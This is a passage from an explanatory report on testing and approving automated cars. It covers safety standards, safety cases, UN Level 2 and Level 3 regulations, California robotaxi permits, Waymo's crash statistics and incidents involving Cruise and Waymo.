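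All these results depend on the simulation being right. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reproduced a recorded cut-in with Apollo, an automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The gap when the manoeuvre began was 7 metres in the recording but about 36 metres in the simulation, because Apollo had noticed the other car and slowed down. Apollo may have driven sensibly, but this run does not show that it can handle a 7-metre cut-in.

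Engineers check a simulation by running the same scenario on a track and comparing, for example, when the car detected the hazard, how hard it braked and how much room was left. A simulation that matches the track results on dry asphalt may still be wrong about spray from a lorry. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario-based testing needs firmer rules for deciding when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust a simulator.

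### What each standard adds

Several standards cover parts of this work. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the cut-in.

| Document | Subject | In a cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | The radar fails as the other car moves across |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing is broken | The radar works, but the software expects the other car to stay in its lane |
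| ISO 34502 | Choosing and testing scenarios | Which gaps and speeds to test |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components that use artificial intelligence | The training data contained too few cars towing trailers |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole automated driving system | How design and test evidence fit together |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Whether the argument that cut-ins are under control holds up |

ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), is the oldest of these and applies to all modern cars. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether people could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development has to be. Control often depends on the driver braking or steering, so engineers can't simply reuse a supervised car's rating for a car without a driver.

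A car can also be dangerous when every part works. In 2018, the radar and lidar on Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg, but the car failed to predict her path. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of shortcoming.

The two most recent documents are less settled than full standards. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for artificial intelligence. The adaptation is needed because engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour back to a written requirement, as they can with ordinary code. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and 4 systems as a whole.

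UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, sets out claims that a developer should support, but does not prescribe tests. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a claim that the car perceives its surroundings well enough. The developer must at least report how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there, and may add other measures. This approach leaves room for new methods, but two companies can follow the standard and produce evidence that nobody can compare.

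### The structure of a safety case

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) names the parts of a safety case as a goal (the claim), an argument and evidence. Developers often draw the result as a tree, in which each claim rests on narrower ones until it reaches something a person can inspect. A small tree for a robotaxi with a safety driver might look like this:

- Claim: the taxi is acceptably safe on the mapped streets of one town, in dry weather, at up to 40 mph.
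  - Argument: it is safe if faults, ordinary traffic and situations it cannot handle are each under control, and if the company would notice a change.
    - Claim: faults do not cause unreasonable risk. Evidence: hazard analysis, and tests in which engineers disable parts of the car.
    - Claim: the taxi copes with foreseeable traffic. Evidence: scenario results, with track tests that support the simulation.
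    - Claim: when the taxi cannot cope, the safety driver takes over in time. Evidence: training records, takeover times and footage of drivers at work.
    - Claim: the company would detect a decline in safety. Evidence: monitoring data and records of what staff did about them.

When the company removes the driver, the third of the narrower claims has to change to something like "when the taxi cannot continue, it detects this and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself". The evidence for the old claim is then irrelevant, and the company needs tests of backup brakes and power, and an analysis of where on these streets a taxi can safely stop.

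The same claim about traffic also becomes harder to support without a safety driver. An automatic fallback starts only if the system detects a problem. A safety driver can also catch mistakes the system doesn't detect, such as driving towards a pedestrian it has classified as a shadow. With no driver to catch these mistakes, the evidence about perception has to be strong enough to support the claim on its own.

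*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes ways to separate the argument about risk from the argument about confidence, which gives the reasons to believe the evidence. The 36-metre cut-in belongs in the confidence argument, because even when a report truthfully states that the car passed, the reader needs to know what the test was.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

A developer who wants permission to proceed may write a safety case to support a conclusion fixed in advance. UL 4600 gives the writer considerable latitude. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), whoever creates the case is responsible even for defining "safe", although the standard includes long lists of prompts to make omissions less likely.

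In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the most important dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must already be safe. People assessing an automated car could make the same assumption after it has driven a few million uneventful miles.

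The usual safeguard is independent assessment, because an assessor with no stake in the launch can ask for tests that the developer left out. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave criticised that firm for failing to do its job. Assessors need access to the underlying data, enough time and expertise to disagree with the developer, and preferably a fee that does not depend on their conclusion.

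Safety performance indicators are more promising because driving data can show that a developer's safety claim is false. UL 4600 requires them. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, the case might assume that the car passes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 passes. If the fleet's data show one in 2,000, the claim is false and the company has to act, even if nobody has been hurt. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) observe that developers often don't explain why their chosen indicators should keep the car safe, and propose further indicators to monitor whether the first set is working. One of these might count near misses that the first set gave no warning of.

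A developer can also write objections into the safety case. Safety engineers call these defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Salako and Muhammad note that under Assurance 2.0, a recent approach to safety cases, developers should address defeaters explicitly. A defeater for the claim about cut-ins might be that the simulator overestimates grip on wet roads. The developer then has to run the wet-track test, restrict the car to dry weather or explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable. Listing defeaters makes it easier to see what the developer has considered. However, a biased author may list only those that are easy to answer, so assessors should be able to add their own.

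California's new rules will test how well these safeguards work together. The state now requires manufacturers to prepare a safety case, as do the United Nations' 2026 rules for automated driving. The California DMV does not prescribe a standard because, it says, no single overarching one exists. Instead, it asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used. Companies need only submit a comprehensive description of the case and of how the evidence supports it, because the DMV decided that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. That is understandable for a licensing department, but an applicant's own summary is the part of a safety case most likely to read as advocacy. The department can ask for more, and the strength of its review will depend heavily on how often it does.

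## Approving Level 2 and Level 3 cars, 2020 to 2026

In California, the department reviewing a driverless car may see only the company's summary of its safety case. Under United Nations vehicle rules, an authority also audits the design, tests the car and receives reports after approval. Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, entered into force on 22 January 2021. Regulation 171, for Level 2 systems, followed in September 2024. It came later because authorities had been approving simpler Level 2 features under an older steering regulation, and UNECE wrote Regulation 171 for features that the older regulation did not allow.

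| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's job | Supervise all the time | Stay available to take over |
| Roads | Any that the system suits | Divided roads without pedestrians or cyclists |
| What the car checks | Hands and gaze | Seat, belt and signs that the driver is available |
| Hazard ahead | Driver must catch what the system misses | System must cope |
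| Top speed | National speed limit | 130 km/h |

### Warning a distracted driver at Level 2

UNECE sets a deadline for each warning when the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h. The deadlines below are counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

| Step | Driver looks away | Driver lets go |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
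| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Order to take control | 13 s | None required |
| Car begins to stop itself | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

A car at 130 km/h covers about 650 metres in 18 seconds. The driver can look away for just under five seconds, or 180 metres, without the system having to give a warning. Looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds can be enough to count as paying attention again, so manufacturers also have to deal with drivers who keep glancing up and down. Looking at the dashboard does not count as paying attention. If the car has had to begin stopping itself more than once in a trip, the system must stay off until the car is next started.

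These checks are stricter than the steering-wheel sensor that Tesla's Autopilot relied on for years. They still measure only where the driver is looking, which was not enough to prevent the crashes in Victor's test-track experiment.

### Hands off the wheel, and overtaking unasked

A Level 2 car can begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change in three ways. The driver can order it, the car can propose it and wait for confirmation, or the car can announce it and go ahead. BMW's Motorway Assistant uses the second method, and the driver confirms a lane change by looking in the correct direction. The original text of Regulation 171 had full rules for the first two methods, but its paragraphs on the third method and on hands-off driving were blank.

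A United Nations notice (2025) records amendments to the regulation. According to car industry analysts at S&P Global, the rules now allow hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the system starts. In January 2026 a UN working party backed further changes. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, explains that these would let cars start manoeuvres themselves, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all roads, including city streets. The group calls the technology risky.

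Norway's delegate shared some of that concern. He welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the changes might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The working party nonetheless sent the draft to a vote in June 2026. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates to April, would let cars drive hands-free at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

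Norway's objection fairly describes the driver's job, because once the car steers and decides when to overtake, the driver has little left to do except watch.

### Reports after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must tell the authority about any crash that injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds beforehand. It must then investigate whether the system contributed. If the system needs a remedy, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

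Manufacturers also report at least once a year on how far their cars drove with the system active, how often drivers failed to respond and how often the system switched itself off. NHTSA had no comparable mileage data when it investigated Autopilot. Even with this data, safety comparisons can mislead, because motorway miles in good weather are safer than average whether or not the system is active.

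S&P Global names the Chinese company Geely among those with approval under Regulation 171. Tesla has sought European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) through the Dutch vehicle authority, relying on Regulation 171 for the functions it covers and on an exemption in EU law for others. Such an exemption at first applies only in the country that grants it, and other member states can decide whether to accept it. Buyers can learn little about what a car can do from its approval alone, since each manufacturer lists its own features, speeds and road types in the application. Approved cars may differ, for example, in whether they can change lanes or only keep to one.

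### A Level 3 trip, from activation to stopping

The United Nations requires a Level 3 system to be off whenever the car starts. The driver has to switch it on deliberately, and it may engage only if the driver is seated, belted and available, the car has passed its self-check, the data recorder works, and the road and weather are suitable. If one of these conditions lapses, for example because the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the car normally issues a takeover request.

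For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, the car must issue its takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then braking at 4 m/s² takes about 520 metres. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a sudden downpour, the car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem.

At 130 km/h the sensors must reach at least 150 metres ahead, which the car covers in just over four seconds. A driver cannot be relied on to take over in that time, so the system has to stop for a blocked lane by itself. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 of the 150 metres, which leaves the system about half a second to react. At 60 km/h the minimum range is 46 metres, which leaves about 1.1 seconds at the same braking rate.

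To take over after a request, the driver holds the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel does not switch the system off. When the driver takes over, the car must not switch to a Level 2 mode, though it may reduce its steering support gradually. That is a sensible precaution given how long drivers in the Leeds simulator took to steer steadily again.

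If nobody responds, the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre, switches on the hazard lights and drives to the safest stopping place it can reach. If there is a severe fault, the car may begin the manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds. After stopping, it stays there until someone drives it away, and the system remains unavailable until the next start.

### What the recorder keeps

Every Level 3 car must carry a recorder that logs when the system switches on and off, each takeover request and its cause, emergency manoeuvres, serious faults and collisions. Each entry identifies the software version. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in the standard impact tests.

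The clock may be off by a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. But the entries must show the order of events, so an investigator can tell whether the request came before the driver grabbed the wheel. The required entries do not include camera images or other evidence of what the system perceived, so they are more useful for establishing who was driving than for judging how well the system drove.

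### The careful driver in a cut-in

Where no fixed rule applies, the car must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The United Nations offers two models of that driver as guidance. In the simpler one, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then increases to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

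If it builds up evenly, the gap that this driver needs, in metres, is

gap = 1.75*v* − 0.46 + (*v* − 2.28)² / 15.2

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The 1.75 adds up the three times, and the last term is the distance that closes under full braking. At 10 m/s the driver needs about 21 metres.

The binding cut-in formula described earlier gives about 12 metres at the same closing speed, but it applies later, when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the line. If that car drifts sideways at 1 m/s from the middle of a typical lane, the 21 metres will have shrunk to about 13 when the formula applies. The legal minimum is therefore close to what the model driver could manage.

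The second model describes a driver who anticipates the cut-in and brakes gently before it happens. Neither modelled driver gets tired or looks at a phone, so a system that matched them would improve on many real people. A system that reacts faster could also avoid some collisions that count as unpreventable under the models. The regulation acknowledges this but does not require systems to avoid those collisions.

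### Track and road tests

The authority chooses the exact speeds and distances for the track tests, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one known test. The car has to stop for a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and respond to vehicles cutting in, with some cut-ins harder to handle than others. It must not brake hard for something harmless, such as a manhole cover. In another test, much as in Victor's experiment, the vehicle ahead swerves away to reveal a stationary obstacle, but here the car has to avoid it without a supervisor.

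Testers also simulate a fault in at least one component. They do not test several faults at once, so for those the authority relies on its audit of the manufacturer's analysis. Simulation can supplement the physical tests but not replace them.

Road tests come last. The authority picks routes with tight bends, merging traffic and changing light, and takes the car close to the limits of its operating domain. These drives can expose odd behaviour in ordinary traffic, but they are far too short to establish a crash rate.

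### From 60 to 130 km/h

In September 2020, before the original regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Switzerland called the increase counterproductive because it was revising its traffic law around a 60 km/h limit, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a revised version in June 2022, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

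An earlier amendment had extended the regulation to buses and lorries, after the United Nations at first limited it to passenger cars. However, only cars and light vans may make ordinary lane changes, such as overtaking.

Before pulling out, the car must have enough clear road behind it that an approaching driver need not brake harder than 3 m/s². If the car holds its speed, the distance is

distance = Δ*v* × 0.4 s + Δ*v*² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + own speed × 1 s

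where Δ*v* is the difference between the two speeds. If the sensors detect nobody, the car must assume that someone is approaching just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the speed limit, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. A car stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h would then need to see about 113 metres behind it. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a driver arriving at 200 km/h from just beyond that range would have to brake at about 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

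### The first Level 3 cars

Japan approved Honda's Level 3 system in 2020, and Legend saloons equipped with it were on the road the following year. According to China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), the system was designed for congested motorways, had limited use and was later discontinued.

Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and cleared a 95 km/h version in late 2024. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 also worked at up to 60 km/h. Both needed good weather and an approved German motorway, and their low speed limits made them useful mainly in traffic jams for most of their history. S&P Global puts the price at €6,000 to €7,000. Few other countries had changed their traffic law to let drivers use such systems, although Croatia and the Czech Republic had.

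### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its AutoDrive system in 2025. S&P Global reports that the company cited cost, the difficulty of validation and limited interest from buyers. BMW is dropping Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series in 2026. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class and EQS.

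Both German companies are instead selling more capable Level 2 systems. BMW's allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h and costs much less than its Level 3 system. The driver has to keep watching the road, but the system works on far more journeys.

### China's first approvals

On 15 December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. According to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, the Arcfox may drive itself at up to 80 km/h within a single lane on designated motorways and expressways in Beijing. The Changan is limited to 50 km/h in congested parts of Chongqing. Drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long or unfasten their seat belts.

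These approvals go further than test permits because they cover products, which can carry ordinary licence plates. But only organisations in the pilot may operate the cars, so private buyers cannot drive them. The public can book rides through an app.

Before the mandatory version of China's automated driving standard, GB 44721, was in force, officials assessed each model's plan, tested the product, evaluated how the company had carried out the plan and then held a final review. Sun Hang, a standards engineer, told China Daily that assessors treat the cars' artificial intelligence as a black box and check it against basic safety requirements. Assessors therefore don't have to explain a neural network's decisions, but the result depends heavily on which situations they test.

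Later permits have mostly been for trials. City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* describes trials in Shanghai at up to 80 km/h on clear days, with BMW among the permitted brands. So BMW is still testing Level 3 in China while withdrawing it from the 7 Series. Vimal's *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* reported in October 2026 that Volkswagen had permission for trials in Hefei.

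### Who is liable

At Level 2, Regulation 171 leaves responsibility with the driver, even for a manoeuvre the car starts. A manufacturer can still be liable for a defective product. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and a third to Tesla for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot.

Under German law, the registered keeper of a Level 3 car is liable to crash victims regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays them. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A driver who ignores a takeover request, or an obvious sign that something is wrong, can also be liable. S&P Global says that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3, which is a fair summary of the commercial risk but simplifies German law.

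According to City News Service, rules adopted in China in June 2025 give the manufacturer the main responsibility while the system is active, and make drivers liable if they fail to take over when asked. An official quoted by China Daily was less specific, saying that responsibility can be divided among the driver, the manufacturer and the system's supplier. Gong Min, an analyst at the bank UBS, expects disputes over whether a car was within its operating conditions when it crashed. The manufacturer often holds the data that would settle such a dispute, which puts the driver at a disadvantage.

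### A flawed idea or a poor first product?

One explanation for the retreat is that Level 3 cannot work well because it lets drivers stop paying attention but requires them to take over within seconds. Research on takeover times supports this concern. The companies gave commercial reasons instead, though they had little incentive to call their own products unsafe. The German fleets were probably too small for their crash records to show whether Level 3 was safe.

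The economic version of this argument is stronger. A Level 3 car has to handle emergencies, keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond, and stop by itself if the driver doesn't. Changan's model has backups for braking, steering, power and four other functions. The manufacturer therefore pays for much of what a Level 4 car needs, but the buyer still has to stay awake. Cheaper sensors and computers would weaken this objection. S&P Global expects them to improve the prospects for Level 3, though it forecasts much faster growth for advanced Level 2 systems until 2030.

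The evidence better supports the other explanation, that the first operating domains were too narrow to attract buyers. Few people would pay €6,000 for a feature that works in motorway traffic jams in good weather, especially when a cheaper system takes over the steering on the rest of the journey. Raising Drive Pilot's limit to 95 km/h did not make it succeed, but that is still slower than much motorway traffic. China's pilot does not show which explanation is right, because its cars are at least as restricted and private buyers cannot have them. A fairer test of demand would be a Level 3 car that works at 130 km/h, in rain and at night. The United Nations has allowed that speed since January 2023, but neither German system reached it before its maker changed plans.

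## Taking the driver out of the car, 2018 to 2026

Unlike the makers of Level 3 cars, robotaxi companies want to remove the driver. California makes them do it in stages, under two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine companies, decides whether the company may carry passengers in the car and charge them.

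### California's permits

In 2018, California began allowing companies to test cars on its roads with nobody at the wheel. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Driverless Vehicle Testing, Use OK in California* (2018), a company had to notify local authorities, fit a link to a remote operator, submit a plan for dealing with the police, and certify that the car met federal safety standards or had an exemption. The version of the rules adopted in April 2026 requires a safety case, which the 2018 version did not.

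| Stage | Test miles already driven | Other main requirements | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads | Trials in controlled conditions, $5 million of insurance or equivalent, safety case | Free rides only |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | Link to remote staff, plan for police and firefighters | Free rides only |
| Deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | Updated safety case, records of crashes, hard braking and stalled cars | Up to the CPUC |
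| Charging fares | No more | DMV deployment permit, CPUC permit, passenger safety plan | Paying |

The mileages are for light vehicles; heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each testing stage, most of which can be driven in other states. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the deployment requirements. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, lists 14 subjects for the safety case, including remote operations, misuse by passengers and incident investigation. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* also includes the ban on fares during testing.

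Before approving a deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define the phrase, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The DMV, a licensing department, therefore has to make an engineering judgement, though it can consult outside experts.

A company that already has a deployment permit needs fresh approval from the DMV for any of seven changes: a different SAE level, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, the removal of a restriction such as "not in fog", a new vehicle model, or different days or hours, such as starting to run on Sundays. For an ordinary car, the company must drive 25,000 more test miles and update the safety case. It can replace the software that does the driving without fresh approval, unless the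 new software brings one of the seven changes with it.

The omission is understandable because companies change their software often and the DMV could hardly review every version. But a new version can weaken the value of the mileage record that helped a company get its permit.

The two agencies don't always approve an expansion at the same time. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, a year after the DMV approved the same areas. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports that the new territory covers 18 counties and that the CPUC had suspended its review at one point. In a letter on the application, the CPUC (2026) explained that it leaves driving safety to the DMV and focuses on permits and passenger service.

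The CPUC changed some of its own rules on 3 December 2026. *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), an article on Teslarati, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, reports that driverless cars may now serve any airport that consents. The CPUC also required more companies to publish where their cars can operate, over the objections of Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

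### How Waymo approves a release

Because the DMV does not review each software version, Waymo decides for itself whether one is ready. In 2025 Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company described the process. Engineers test the candidate release against criteria that include how well it avoids collisions in staged conflicts, how many crashes simulations predict, and whether it is secure against hackers. Senior managers then weigh the remaining risk and approve or reject the release.

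Some of the criteria require comparison with a human standard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that nobody had a fully satisfactory set of measures. Performing better than people at their worst would be too easy, so Waymo looks for a benchmark that reflects a normally safe driver in the same situation.

Before removing the driver, Waymo also had to work out what it could learn from its supervised miles. When a test driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done without the takeover and counted any resulting collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applies this method to 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators. The Waymo hit the vehicle ahead in only one event, a simulated collision in which the other vehicle cut in and immediately braked. The mileage was enough to detect moderate or large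 differences in minor collisions. The method is a sensible way to learn from takeovers, though it depends on the simulator correctly predicting what other road users would have done.

Before opening to the public in a new city, Waymo maps the streets, tests with specialists at the wheel, and then runs cars without them. It can now complete the driverless stage quickly. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company said in July 2026 it would soon test without a driver in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, and that by 2 September it was opening all three to the public, bringing its service to 14 cities. Local problems such as snow, unusual junctions or school-bus rules need new evidence, but a test of the backup brakes may apply anywhere.

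Waymo had the German testing firm TÜV SÜD audit its safety-case programme in 2025. The audit is a useful check on the process, but Waymo still writes the criteria, runs the tests and signs the approval.

### Aurora's case for one motorway

Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, based its approval on a published safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the lorry drives proficiently when everything works, it fails safely, the company keeps fixing the problems it finds, the lorry copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

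In April 2025 Aurora declared its safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston complete and began driverless commercial trips, at first only by day and in good weather. Aurora's own leadership made the decision, and Texas did not then require an official to approve a safety case.

Aurora added night driving that summer. Its evidence on brakes and backup computers still applied, but it needed new evidence that the lorry could detect hazards far enough ahead in the dark. For this it cited a laser sensor with a range of more than 450 metres. A longer route to El Paso raised further questions, such as where a lorry could safely stop. Building the safety case one route at a time keeps these questions manageable, as a fixed line does for a driverless train.

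But within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the cab because PACCAR, which built the lorry, asked it to. Aurora said that the observer was not there to drive and that the system did not need one. PACCAR was evidently less comfortable with the vehicle than Aurora was, and Aurora's safety case could do little to settle the disagreement because only Aurora had accepted it.

### Waymo's crash record

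Waymo has by far the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. Its crash data come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. To estimate the human crash rate for comparison, researchers combine police crash records with estimates of miles driven in the same areas, then add an allowance for unreported crashes. They count crashed vehicles per million miles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers hit each other, both have crashed.

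The results below come from two peer-reviewed comparisons by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, and from an insurance-claims analysis by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the insurer Swiss Re, who worked with Waymo.

| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crash reported to police | 55% |
| Kusano, 2024 | 7.1 million | Any reported injury | 80% |
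| Di Lillo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Claim for property damage | 88% |
| Di Lillo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Claim for injury | 92% |
| Kusano, 2025 | 56.7 million | Serious injury or worse | 85% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later comparison with human drivers, notes that the largest reduction in the 2025 study was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. This is plausible because these crashes often involve a driver who didn't look or ran a red light.

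Waymo's staff or business partners produced all of these studies, and critics have questioned the benchmarks. The allowance for unreported crashes is an estimate, and the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Di Lillo and colleagues addressed the objection about old cars by also comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap. The comparisons also cover mainly city streets, so they don't establish how safe Waymo's later freeway service is.

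*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco without relying on Waymo's own analysis.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver | 995,000 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, pilot | 461,000 | 58.6 |
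| Cruise without a driver, deployment | 266,000 | 63.9 |

Waymo's rate is based on only 14 crashes, too few to distinguish it from the rate for Uber's drivers. The study also includes two smaller sets of human ride-hail driving, taken from reports by Cruise, with rates of 36.2 and 50.5. These rates are probably higher because they include minor bumps that drivers tend not to report. Cruise's own crash rate was about four times that of Uber's drivers, but only about a fifth higher than the highest of the three human rates. Anyone quoting a percentage reduction in crashes should say what counted as a crash for both the automated cars and the human drivers.

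Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. At the national rate used in RAND's mileage calculation, human drivers would have about two deaths in 200 million miles. They would have roughly a one in nine chance of none, so even a record without deaths over that distance would fall short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. A fair comparison has to include such crashes because the human rate does too. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets, and it would be surprising if they did not also cause fewer deaths, but the mileage up to February 2026 was too low to establish this.

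### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, had been Waymo's main rival. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved expanded services for both companies, according to its draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026). A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped.

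The car then started moving again because the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. It had lost track of the woman, who was underneath the car. The car dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph before a wheel began behaving abnormally and the system stopped it. She survived with severe injuries.

A careful human driver might not have avoided the first impact, but almost anyone who had just run over a person would have stayed where they were and looked. Pulling over is normally a better fallback than staying stopped, and a safety case would usually count it in the car's favour. Here it caused further harm because the car's software had misidentified what had happened.

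Senior people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings that day with the DMV, NHTSA and other agencies, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event, sometimes over a failing internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a version that ended before the car started moving again. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

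The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how the cars responded to a collision. Its chief executive resigned. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive them. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

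The permit system worked in that officials took the fleet off the road with a single letter, but they depended on the company for the facts. California's 2026 rules allow immediate suspension for misrepresenting safety information, but their data-recorder requirement still covers only the 30 seconds before a collision, so it would not cover the dragging, which happened afterwards.

### School buses, floods and roadworks

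American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has its lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 someone filmed a Waymo driving round such a bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then counted about 20 similar violations, including several after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. The recall was a formal filing for a software update that Waymo had already installed. Violations in Austin continued into January 2026.

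No child was hurt in these incidents, so they do not appear in the crash rates. They still matter because every car in the fleet runs the same software. A fault in one release can make cars in several cities misjudge school buses on the same morning, while a human driver's mistake involves only one car.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars again after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). By October, the company said it had fixed the problem.

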